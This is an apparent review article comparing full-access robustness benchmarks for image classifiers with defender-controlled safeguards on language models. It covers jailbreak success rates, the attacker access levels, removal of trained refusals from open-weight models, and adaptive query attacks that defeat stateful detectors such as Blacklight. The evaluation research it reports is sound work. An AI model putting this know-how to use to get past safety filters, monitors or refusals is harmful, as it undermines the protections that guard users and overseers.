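# Full-access robustness benchmarks and defender-controlled deployment: comparing image classifiers with language-model safeguards

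## What is compared: attacker access, robustness scores and progress

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to behave as its developers intend when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Much of the early research was on image classifiers, neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Many of the same researchers now work on large language models, where they usually worry that the model will give a harmful answer it should have refused to give.

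Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the robustness of image classifiers as largely unsolved after a decade and more than 9,000 papers, since anyone with full access to a classifier can still easily find pictures that fool it. Language models seem to be doing better. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests leading models, describes safeguards that an expert broke in ten minutes and others, on a system released six months later, that withstood attack for over seven hours.

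Both accounts can be right, because the testing conditions differ. Image researchers usually give the attacker full access to the model. A company that runs a language model on its own machines gives attackers only the model's replies, and it can add filters, monitor user accounts and fix weaknesses as it finds them. Some of the language models' advantage may therefore come from limits on what attackers can see and do, and would disappear if attackers had the same access that they have in image classifier tests.

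### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning system produce a wrong output. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, adds the restriction that most image research uses. The attacker starts from a natural picture x and may submit only a picture x′ whose distance from x, D(x, x′), is at most some small ε. The distance is often the largest change to any single pixel value, and a common limit is 8/255, about 3% of the available range. Researchers assume that such a small change doesn't alter the picture's true content, so a new answer from the classifier must be a mistake.

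With the limit fixed, robustness becomes a definite quantity. Carlini and colleagues write one version of it as

average over test pairs (x, y) of [ the maximum of L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ]

where f is the classifier, y the correct label and L a measure of how wrong the answer is. Robust accuracy is the yes-or-no version: a picture counts as correct only if no permitted x′ gets a wrong label. The maximum is what makes this hard to measure. Ordinary accuracy needs only a few hundred random samples, but random samples rarely find the worst case. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing it. Testers therefore run an attack, which is a deliberate search for the worst input, and report what it found.

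Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that language models have made progress in this field harder to define and measure. They define a jailbreak as a text input that bypasses a language model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets an answer. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing, Davies sets a stricter standard. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate help with a harmful project over many exchanges. A model that can be made to produce one toxic remark may still resist a universal jailbreak, so the success rate per request and the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak are not interchangeable measures.

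### Levels of access

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of attacker access. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. A black-box attacker with scores can only send inputs and see the probability the model gives each possible label or next word. An attacker with the least access sees only the final label or text, as an ordinary user of a chat assistant does.

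That lowest level covers very different attackers. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) assumes an attacker who submits one prompt, reads one reply and knows nothing about the safety classifiers around the model. The black-box attacker in *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, can read refusals, revise the prompt and try again, and can test attacks on a substitute model first. A system that scores well against the one-prompt attacker could still score badly against the persistent one.

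Knowledge of the defence is separate from access to gradients. An attacker may know which filter a company uses without having any gradients, or have a model's gradients without knowing that a filter sits in front of it. Carlini and colleagues want testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works even in black-box settings, an assumption security researchers call Kerckhoffs' principle. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and cannot be extracted by querying the system. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, since resisting such an attacker is the bare minimum.

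In one experiment, an attacker gained far more from being able to test against the whole defence than from having gradients. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, attacked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with published parameters, behind a filter that screens incoming prompts. They used 50 harmful requests, repeated the experiment three times and allowed the search up to 512 candidate inputs at each of 100 steps. The search succeeded on 88% of requests when it ran against the complete system, filter included, but on only 8% when it ran against the bare model and the researchers then tried the result on the complete system. Adding gradients to the search against the complete system lowered success from 88% to 42.7%, although this average is unreliable because the three runs gave 42%, 82% and 4%. The version without gradients still relied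 on the model's internal scores, so a user who saw only replies could not have run it unchanged.

Published parameters also let an attacker change the model. The white-box attacker of an image benchmark may read everything but must leave the classifier as it is. Rando and colleagues point out that the exercise would otherwise be trivial, because the attacker could retrain the classifier to be inaccurate. Someone who downloads a language model can retrain it or cut parts out of it, and need not care if it gets worse at everything else as long as it gives up the harmful information. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques remove trained refusals cheaply, users can switch off any added monitoring, and the developer cannot patch a copy on someone else's machine. Image benchmarks do not test whether a defence survives this kind of tampering. *SoK* uses a rule closer to theirs,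 giving its white-box attacker the parameters and gradients but not allowing retraining.

### What a white-box score can bound

An attacker with full access can do everything an outsider can, because they can ignore the extra information. Let W be a system's robust accuracy under the best possible white-box attack, and B its robust accuracy under the best possible black-box attack on the same task with the same limits. Then W ≤ B, which is why Carlini and colleagues say that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness but not the other way round. A system should therefore do at least as well against weaker attackers as it does against white-box ones.

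Nobody can observe W directly, however. Testers run a particular attack and record a score T. A better attack might have broken more, so W ≤ T, and the measured score is only an upper bound on true worst-case robustness. Chen and colleagues state both W ≤ B and W ≤ T, but these inequalities do not imply T ≤ B. The measured score is a trustworthy lower bound on robustness to weaker attackers only if the tested attack came close to the best one available.

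Image researchers call this problem gradient masking. Some defences distort a model's gradients so that attacks that follow them fail, even though the images that fool the model still exist. Attackers have found such images by querying the model from outside and reading its labels, or by computing gradients from a different loss function. A white-box test that relied on the distorted gradients would have reported a minimum level of robustness that an attacker without internal access could push the model below.

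The gap between T and W is probably wider for language models. Gradient methods work well on images because pixels can be changed by small, continuous amounts. In text, an attacker has to choose among separate words or word fragments, and a small change in wording can shift the model's behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on text unreliable, and note that one widely used method takes 500 steps, with 512 queries at each, to tune a string of 20 tokens (the fragments in which a model reads text). In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) add that automated attacks typically succeed well under 100% of the time even on undefended language models, whereas white-box attacks could generally break undefended image models completely.

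A high robustness score can be misleading when a defence alters the input at random. Chen and colleagues tested safety detectors of this kind against an attacker who could append 20 tokens to a request, and the detectors kept more than 60% robustness. They did not believe the figure, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. So they also calculated certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no change below a certain size can succeed. For a detector built on Llama-3-8B, the proof covered about six substituted tokens on average. Neither the proof nor the attack result establishes how robust the detector is between six and 20 tokens.

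### A gap in level and a change over time

Different access can explain why one field scores higher than the other, but it can explain part of a rise within one field only if attackers' access decreased or developers' control increased during that period. Suppose, as a simplification, that a language model's score in a given year is m + a, where m is its score against an attacker with full access and a is the amount added by restricting that access. The change between two years is then (m₂ − m₁) + (a₂ − a₁). If attackers had the same access and the developer had the same control in both years, a₂ − a₁ is zero and the whole rise is due to the model.

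Developers now do more to defend their systems. The UK AI Security Institute links the gains it measured to new training techniques, added real-time monitoring, and faster discovery and repair of universal jailbreaks. Training changes the model itself, so its effect would show up in m. Monitoring and repair depend on the developer's control of the system, so their effect belongs largely in a. A developer can increase a without changing an outside attacker's formal access, for example by adding a filter that nobody outside can inspect.

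Robustness scores also differ when attackers have equal access. *SoK* (2025), another review of attacks and defences, ran the same 16 black-box attacks on models with and without published parameters, with no added defences. Attacks succeeded on 26.5% of requests to the closed models and 36.8% of requests to the open ones. Access cannot explain this gap, because it was the same for both groups. The gap seems to come mainly from the open models answering more of the undisguised harmful requests, since the attacks produced new harmful answers at almost the same rate in both groups (20.4% and 21.2%).

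The gap between companies can be even larger. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models under identical conditions. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. These figures compare the models in July 2026 and don't show a trend over time.

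Measuring a trend in robustness requires running the same attack on successive models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, comes close to this. It tested three Claude models with two families of automated attack and used the same panel of five judge models to check the apparent successes. The attacks succeeded on 5.76% of harmful requests to Opus 4.8, 2.72% to Fable 5 and 8.19% to Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. Three models from one company are too few to overturn the Institute's finding, but they show that a later release can be easier to attack.

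A real improvement in robustness scores may also leave worst-case security unchanged. Rando and colleagues accept that newer language models may be harder to attack, and call this progress on average-case weaknesses. They think worst-case security has barely improved, because most models still give harmful answers under attack. Image benchmarks try to measure the worst case, so a rise in robust accuracy is a different kind of progress from a fall in the success rate of a few standard jailbreaks.

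### Other differences between the fields

Four further differences could produce a gap between images and language even if every attacker had the same access.

Image attackers may change each pixel only slightly, while jailbreakers may write any prompt. This limit exists because an image attack is judged against the original picture. If the attacker replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier is right to answer "dog". Jailbreaks need no such reference, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. This difference puts language models at a disadvantage, since their attackers can choose from far more inputs.

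Success is harder to judge for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers, because a wrong label is easy to recognise but harmfulness takes judgement. Researchers often leave that judgement to another language model, which may count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one. A defence whose filter resembles the judge can also earn a near-perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) observes that researchers can attack any image, benign or not, but have demonstrated jailbreaks only on prompts with malicious intent. Some researchers conclude that the language problem is easier, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs rather than get every input right. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, which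 makes it hard to define what the model must never output. Schwinn and colleagues see an advantage for language-model defences, because a filter can check the meaning of a long answer, while a classifier's single label leaves almost nothing to inspect.

Automated searches that need little compute outperform people at attacking image classifiers, but skilled people still outperform automated searches at attacking language models. Their results depend on the person and how long they keep trying. A weak attack makes a language model look more robust, whether or not the attacker can read its parameters.

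A published image classifier doesn't change after it is tested, so anyone can repeat the attack. Companies update the language models they serve, often without notice. Schwinn and colleagues describe how some companies updated their models to resist a set of 2023 attacks that researchers had developed on open models. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made the models themselves more robust or added a defense around them. The Decoder reported in 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not check whether the final version held because of a configuration problem in the deployed version.

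## Image classifiers attacked with full access: the CIFAR-10 leaderboard

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced it because developers often overestimated their defences and other researchers could not easily tell which ideas worked. Its most widely reported ranking gives the attacker full white-box access and uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, including airplanes, cats and trucks. The best classifier from 2018 labels 44.04% of the attacked photographs correctly, and the current leader labels 73.71%.

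### The score and the attack

Take a classifier f and n test images, where image xᵢ has the correct label yᵢ. Its robust accuracy is

(1/n) × [ number of images for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with max |δⱼ| ≤ 8/255 ]

where δ is the attacker's change to the picture and δⱼ is the change to a single colour value.

A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 3,072 numbers. The attacker may change all of these numbers at once, each by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. The result usually looks like the same picture to a person. Even counting only whole numbers, each picture has up to 17³⁰⁷² permitted versions, which is too many to check. Finding the exact score is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which means no known method solves every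 case in a reasonable time.

The leaderboard therefore reports the result of AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). Three are white-box attacks that use the model's gradients, and together they make up to 19 runs of 100 steps on each image. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores for the ten labels and can make 5,000 queries per image. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as correct only if all four fail. The attacks are the same for every model, which makes the scores comparable, but an attack designed for one model may break more images.

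Croce and Hein also published each attack's separate result, which gives a rough idea of how much full access helps an attacker. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models they tested at this limit scored 7 to 10 points higher against Square Attack alone than against the full set of attacks.

The true robust accuracy of one model on the leaderboard is known to within 0.4 percentage points. A mathematical proof guarantees that no permitted change can succeed on 32.24% of the test images, and AutoAttack failed on 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. However, that model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. RobustBench lists no such proof for the leading models, whose scores are only upper bounds.

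### Hidden gradients and the rules of entry

In 2018, a paper proposing a defence was poor evidence that the defence worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers of all nine claimed robustness against white-box attackers, but none offered a mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, a form of gradient masking in which the defence's design leaves an attacker without useful gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially with adaptive attacks. On their own, the six defences kept at most 9% accuracy under attack, and the seventh kept 55%.

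The defences disrupted the gradients in three ways. Some included a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding the pixel values. Others changed the picture or the network at random, so a gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. A third group put each picture through a long repeated computation before classifying it, which made the gradients shrink to almost nothing or grow uncontrollably.

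The leaderboard's entry rules exclude nearly the same three groups, which are classifiers with zero gradients, classifiers with a random component, and classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each picture. Croce and colleagues exclude these defences because no standard attack measures them reliably, so each one would need its own adaptive attack. They accept that randomness can improve robustness, but it also makes the score harder to define, since the same picture may get different labels on different runs. They promise to lift the restrictions if a reliable standard test appears. RobustBench already admits models with proven robustness.

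DiffPure is a defence that uses an image generator to clean each picture before classification. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists one version at 71.03% under AutoAttack, which would put it near the top of the leaderboard if these rules didn't exist. The same version scores 46.84% under an attack that averages over the defence's randomness.

Defences without randomness had also looked stronger than they were. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 such models and, for all but one, measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight of those. One model fell from a claimed 66.9% to 26.93%. Some developers had overestimated robustness even though they had tried to follow the 2019 testing guide by Carlini and colleagues.

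One of these models was easy to test incorrectly because the numbers it computed for each label were so large that almost every gradient rounded to zero. The first attack in the set left it with 79.67% accuracy, but the second, which does not depend on the size of those numbers, left it with 41.16%. Dividing the numbers by a constant would have restored the gradients without changing any of the model's predicted labels.

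AutoAttack includes a warning for models that the entry rules fail to catch. Since white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, the software marks a result as unreliable if the black-box Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning after testing a defence whose developers had reported 52.4%. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the score to 7.40%. Outsiders can also submit adaptive attacks, and the leaderboard ranks each model by its lowest score from any of these tests.

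### Scores from 2018 to 2026

This table gives the most robust new classifier of each year on RobustBench, with its accuracy on the same pictures before the attack.

| Year | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% |
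| 2024 | 73.71% | 93.68% |

The best score rose by almost 30 points in six years. About 22 of those points came between 2018 and 2020, and only about eight in the next four years.

Attackers had the same access to every classifier in the table. The table lists the 2018 model at 44.04%, the score Croce and Hein measured when they retested it with AutoAttack, rather than the 47.04% its developers reported. Weaker attackers or tighter control by the defender therefore cannot explain any of the rise.

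Developers know in advance which attack their models will face, and this can inflate a score. MeanSparse, a component added to a finished classifier, has the highest AutoAttack score on the leaderboard, at 75.28%. An adaptive attack lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% that the same classifier scored without the component. A second classifier scored 71.07% without MeanSparse and 72.08% with it, but an adaptive attack lowered the second score to 68.94%. These results suggest that a gain of one or two points under AutoAttack alone is weak evidence of progress. They don't prove that MeanSparse weakens a classifier, because the leaderboard reports no comparable adaptive attack on the unmodified versions. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) ranks the models by AutoAttack alone and so names MeanSparse as the most robust.

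The basic training method has changed little. The 2018 model used adversarial training, in which developers attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. The model was one of only two defences in the study by Athalye and colleagues that did not rely on hidden gradients, and it kept 47% accuracy against their attacks. Later leaders use the same idea with larger networks and more images. The 2023 leader trained on 50 million synthetic images and the 2024 leader on 300 million. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) still describes a 2023 recipe of this kind as the state of the art.

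The 2024 model comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the model as first on CIFAR-10, and the leaderboard had no entries from 2025 or 2026 as of April 2026. The gap could mean that progress has stopped, or only that researchers submit fewer models. AutoAttack remains in use. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, published in September 2026, calls it the current standard tool.

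Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how much further this approach could go. They trained classifiers of different sizes on synthetic datasets of different sizes and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited training data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. That estimate assumes training methods stay the same, but the researchers found some room for improvement. With the same training computation as the previous record holder, they beat its score by about one point using a network less than a third of the size.

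CIFAR-10 is also an easy dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66% at the same limit.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy, and the human comparison

An ordinary classifier on the leaderboard, trained without any defence, labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly and 0.0% of attacked ones. The leading robust model scores 93.68% on unaltered pictures, about one point lower. Bunzel argues that this kind of comparison understates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5%. Against that figure, the 98 robust models on the leaderboard are 12 points worse on average, and the ten most robust are almost six points worse. Part of this gap comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average gap was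 7.6 points.

People also mislabel some of the attacked images. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three members of their own team to label the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model got wrong, and the three were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, compared with the model's 73.71%.

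This estimate probably overstates how well people do, because AutoAttack chose the changes to fool the classifier, not the three labellers. The sample is also tiny, and the labellers knew the research.

Some of the images no longer matched their labels. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of four labellers (the three people and OpenAI's GPT-4) got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. Most of these showed no clear object, but in 39% of them the classifier and a majority of the people agreed on the same wrong label. A change of 8/255 can therefore turn a blurry picture of one animal into a passable picture of another, even though the benchmark assumes the correct label stays the same.

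Faulty images make a perfect score unattainable, but they do not explain why the classifier does worse than people. Removing the 727 invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of about 17 points.

### Limits on the defender and the attacker

The benchmark excludes most of the defenses a company could use for a classifier running on its own machines. The attacker has the complete model, so the developer can keep nothing secret. The classifier must choose one of the ten labels, so it cannot reject a suspicious picture. The developer also cannot fix a weakness during the test, because a retrained model would be a new entry.

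The benchmark has no user accounts, and nobody monitors the attacker's queries. At least 7,371 pictures survived every attack on the leading model, and Square Attack used its full 5,000 queries on each, about 37 million in total. A company that received thousands of nearly identical pictures from one account could notice the pattern and ban the user.

The attacker is restricted too, and must start from a given test picture and keep every colour value within 8/255 of the original. They cannot put a sticker on the object, rotate the picture, shift its colours strongly or submit a different photograph. Croce and colleagues list stickers and several other kinds of change as possible subjects for future leaderboards, and warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. Athalye and colleagues note that training against one kind of small change gives only limited protection against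 others.

These restrictions matter for any comparison with a deployed system. An attacker who doesn't know the leading model's parameters but can make large, visible changes to the images could still push the model's accuracy below 73.71%.

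## Image classifiers attacked only from outside

A company that runs an image classifier on its own machines can keep the model's parameters secret. Attackers then have two main options. In a transfer attack, they alter a picture until it fools a model whose parameters they have, and hope it also fools the company's classifier. In a query attack, they send the company's classifier many altered versions of a picture and use the replies to find one it misclassifies. Classifiers can do much better against transfer attacks than against attackers with full access, but query attacks have broken several defences that relied on secrecy.

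### The 2017 competition

Google Brain, an AI research group, organised a contest between attacks and defences at the 2017 NIPS conference (now called NeurIPS). Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report that teams submitted 107 defences and 156 attacks, of which 91 tried to cause any wrong label and 65 tried to cause a particular one. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished photographs, then ran the defences on the altered pictures. For each batch of pictures, they randomly chose whether attacks could change each colour value by at most 4, 8, 12 or 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. No attack could query a defence while preparing a picture.

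The winning defence, from a team at Tsinghua University, labelled 95.3% of the attacked pictures correctly on average. It used a denoiser, a neural network meant to remove the attacker's changes before the picture reaches the classifier. It scored only 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The highest worst-case score was 53.6%, from a team that came 24th in the official ranking.

The averages make the defences look stronger than they were, because weak attacks counted as much as strong ones. Kurakin and colleagues describe the 65 attacks aimed at a particular label as much weaker than the others, and a real attacker would have no reason to use a weak attack. The winners had also prepared for the kind of attack they were likely to face. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), they trained their denoiser on 14 kinds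 of attack.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, 2018) cited the competition as evidence of progress against black-box attacks, but argued that much of the reported progress against white-box attacks was illusory. Their black-box attacker has no access to the model and doesn't know which defence it uses.

They also tested the methods behind the top two entries against a stronger attacker, with changes limited to 2/255, half the smallest limit in the competition. The winners' denoiser kept 75% accuracy against attacks prepared on the undefended classifier, but 0% when the researchers computed gradients through the denoiser and the classifier together. Accuracy with the runner-up's method, which randomly resizes and pads each picture, fell from 36% to about 1%. The actual entries combined these methods with other protections,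 so they might have done somewhat better. In the denoiser test, the stronger attacker gained both knowledge of the defence and gradients through it, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. In the other test, the weaker attacker already knew the defence and had prepared pictures against 21 fixed combinations of resizing and padding, so the drop came from a better attack, not from learning which defence was in place.

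A second competition in 2018 let attackers query the defences and see the label each one chose. It scored a defence by the average size of the smallest change that fooled it. The winning method, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), beat the runner-up by 11.41% on this measure. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes one of the leading attacks, notes that none of the winning models used denoisers. Most of them used variants of ensemble adversarial training, in which developers train a classifier on attacks prepared on several other models.

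That method had not been enough in 2017. The first competition used a classifier from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) as a baseline. It averaged 77.3% but scored 1.9% against the attack that worked best on it.

### Attacks prepared on public models

Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) designed *PubDef* to defend classifiers whose parameters stay secret. They argue that research on white-box attacks assumes attackers have unrealistic powers, and that defending against those powers lowers accuracy on ordinary images too much. A company can hide its model's parameters, return only a label and watch for suspicious series of queries. None of these measures stops someone from using a public model to prepare a misleading picture and submitting it once, so the researchers trained their classifier to resist that attack.

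Their attacker can read every public model built for the same task, use any known attack on those models, and submit finished images to the target. The attacker cannot train a new model or use the target's replies to search for better images.

These rules limit the attacker to *s* × *a* options, each pairing one of *s* public models with one of *a* attack methods. The researchers first considered a defender who trains a separate classifier against each option and chooses among the classifiers at random. In a small trial with four public models and one attack method, the best possible mix of classifiers kept 73.0% accuracy against the best possible mix of attacks. A single classifier trained against all four attacks did better, with accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3% depending on the attack.

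The full defence, called PubDef, follows the second approach. Training looks for the classifier f that minimises

average over training pairs (x, y) of [ L(f(x), y) + π₁L(f(x₁), y) + π₂L(f(x₂), y) + … ]

where y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the answer is, xᵢ is picture x after attack i, and πᵢ is the weight given to that attack. In ordinary adversarial training, developers must attack the classifier again and again as it changes. Here the altered pictures come from other models, so developers can make them all in advance.

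Training against every public model would take a lot of computation, so the researchers trained against four for CIFAR-10. One of these was trained normally, two were trained adversarially in different ways, and one was trained to handle corrupted images. They used three models for CIFAR-100 and for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

They then tested PubDef on each dataset with 24 public models and 11 attack methods, or 264 combinations. Half of the public models had ordinary training and half had some form of robust training. The score is the classifier's accuracy against whichever combination lowered it most. For comparison, they ran the same test on RobustBench's best adversarially trained classifier with the same network design as PubDef.

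| Dataset | Pictures | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Unaltered | 96.3% | 85.3% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attacked | 0.0% | 68.8% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Unaltered | 81.5% | 68.8% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Attacked | 0.0% | 32.8% | 50.8% |
| ImageNet | Unaltered | 80.4% | 63.0% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | Attacked | 0.0% | 36.2% | 63.0% |

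PubDef was more accurate than the adversarially trained classifiers on both attacked and unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, it lost almost no accuracy on unaltered images. The ImageNet score is from the best of several training variants, and another scored 62.3%.

The comparison may be unfair to adversarial training on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The adversarially trained classifiers used there are public, and both appear in the researchers' lists of models for preparing attacks. If the test included attacks prepared on a classifier's own public copy, these classifiers effectively faced a white-box attack while PubDef faced only transfer attacks. Sitawarin and colleagues' definition of a transfer attack excludes such attacks, so they may have left them out. The CIFAR-10 comparison doesn't have this problem, so PubDef's lead of almost 20 points there is the most reliable of the three results.

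PubDef also resisted attacks not used in its training. Its accuracy against the best of all 264 attacks was lower than against the training attacks by only 1.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by 7.6 points on ImageNet. Preparing an attack on four public models at once did not help the attacker on CIFAR-10, where PubDef kept 91.7% accuracy.

However, the defence depends heavily on choosing good training models. Leaving out the model trained against image corruption lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 88.6% to 56.9%. When the researchers picked the four models at random, the average score was 62.9%, below that of the adversarially trained classifier. PubDef therefore requires the defender to anticipate which models attackers will use. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that a well-funded attacker could probably train a private model and might use it to get past the defence.

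### Attackers who can send queries

An attacker with full access can reduce PubDef's CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%. PubDef also does badly against an attacker who can send queries and see the score for each label. Sitawarin and colleagues tested this with Square Attack, the black-box method that RobustBench also uses. They repeated the test with random noise added to each incoming picture, which makes the classifier's outputs less useful to an attacker.

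| Attack on CIFAR-10 pictures | Ordinary classifier | Adversarially trained classifier | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 queries | 36.6% | 77.9% | 55.2% |
| 1,000 queries | 0.2% | 67.3% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 queries, with added noise | 66.2% | 78.9% | 79.8% |

Without the noise, an attack using 1,000 queries removed most of PubDef's advantage over an ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained classifier scored about the same against 1,000 queries as against the best transfer attack.

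The noise put PubDef slightly ahead again, but it also raised the ordinary classifier's score from 0.2% to 66.2%, so most of PubDef's recovery probably comes from the noise. The noise may protect less than these scores suggest, because random defences often score too well against standard attacks, and the researchers used an ordinary Square Attack with a fifth of the queries RobustBench allows. The noise also lowered PubDef's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96.1% to 88.9%.

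A company can also make query attacks harder by returning only labels, without scores. In a separate test, the attacker saw only the chosen label and had 1,000 queries per picture. The smallest changes the attack found averaged about 7/255 for the ordinary classifier, 12/255 for PubDef and 39/255 for the adversarially trained classifier, so adversarial training still gave much more protection than PubDef.

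### Comparing successive queries

A query attack usually sends many nearly identical pictures. Stateful detection stores past queries and checks whether each new one is too similar to them. If it is, the defender can reject the query or ban the account.

Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner proposed the first of these systems in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). They argued that defences against white-box attacks had proved elusive and that researchers should pay more attention to black-box ones. They suggested combining their detector with a defence against transfer attacks, since it cannot detect a search run on a model other than the defender's.

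One defense uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. It then measures the average distance between a new query and the 50 most similar queries from the same account, and bans the account if the distance is too small. An attacker can get around this by spreading the queries over many accounts.

Blacklight, a later system, compares each query with those from all users, so extra accounts don't help the attacker. It rounds the colour values, computes short codes (hashes) from overlapping stretches of the picture, and keeps 50 of them as a fingerprint. If the fingerprint is too similar to a stored one, Blacklight rejects the query. Storage is finite, so the operator has to clear the fingerprints about once a day. Blacklight's developers estimated that an attacker who waited for these resets would need about three years to complete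 the fastest successful attack. They reported that all the attacks they tried failed, even when the attacker rotated, shifted or resized each query to disguise it.

Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, found that standard query attacks failed against Blacklight every time. They then built adaptive versions of six attacks, which use rejections to learn how similar queries can be before the detector flags them. Their attacker doesn't know which detector a service uses, or whether it uses one at all. The detectors stayed on throughout the tests and could reject queries at any stage.

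This table gives the results for Blacklight. The researchers tried each attack on 100 pictures with a limit of 100,000 queries per picture, and the query counts are averages over the successful attempts. CelebaHQ is a collection of face photographs, and the classifier must identify the person.

| Dataset | Standard attacks | Best adaptive attack that sees scores | Best adaptive attack that sees only labels |
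|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 99% (1,540 queries) | 98% (1,294 queries) |
| ImageNet | 0% | 100% (10,551 queries) | 93% (1,006 queries) |
| CelebaHQ | 0% | 100% (7,719 queries) | 98% (167 queries) |

The attacks that used scores could change each colour value by about 13/255, a looser limit than the usual 8/255. For attacks that used only labels, the limit was on the overall size of the change. The standard attacks had the same limits, so the looser limit cannot explain the jump from 0% to almost 100%.

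Three other detectors, including the 2019 system and one for malicious software, also failed against at least one of the adaptive attacks. Feng and colleagues changed the detectors' settings in several ways, but the attacks still succeeded at a high rate. They estimate that the extra queries would cost an attacker between $1 and $18 at the prices of online services.

The original evaluations had the same flaw as many early white-box tests, because they measured a new defence mainly against attacks designed before it existed. The attackers in Feng and colleagues' tests had no access to the classifier's parameters, but succeeded because they could learn about the detector by querying it. Keeping the defence secret at the start therefore did not protect it for long.

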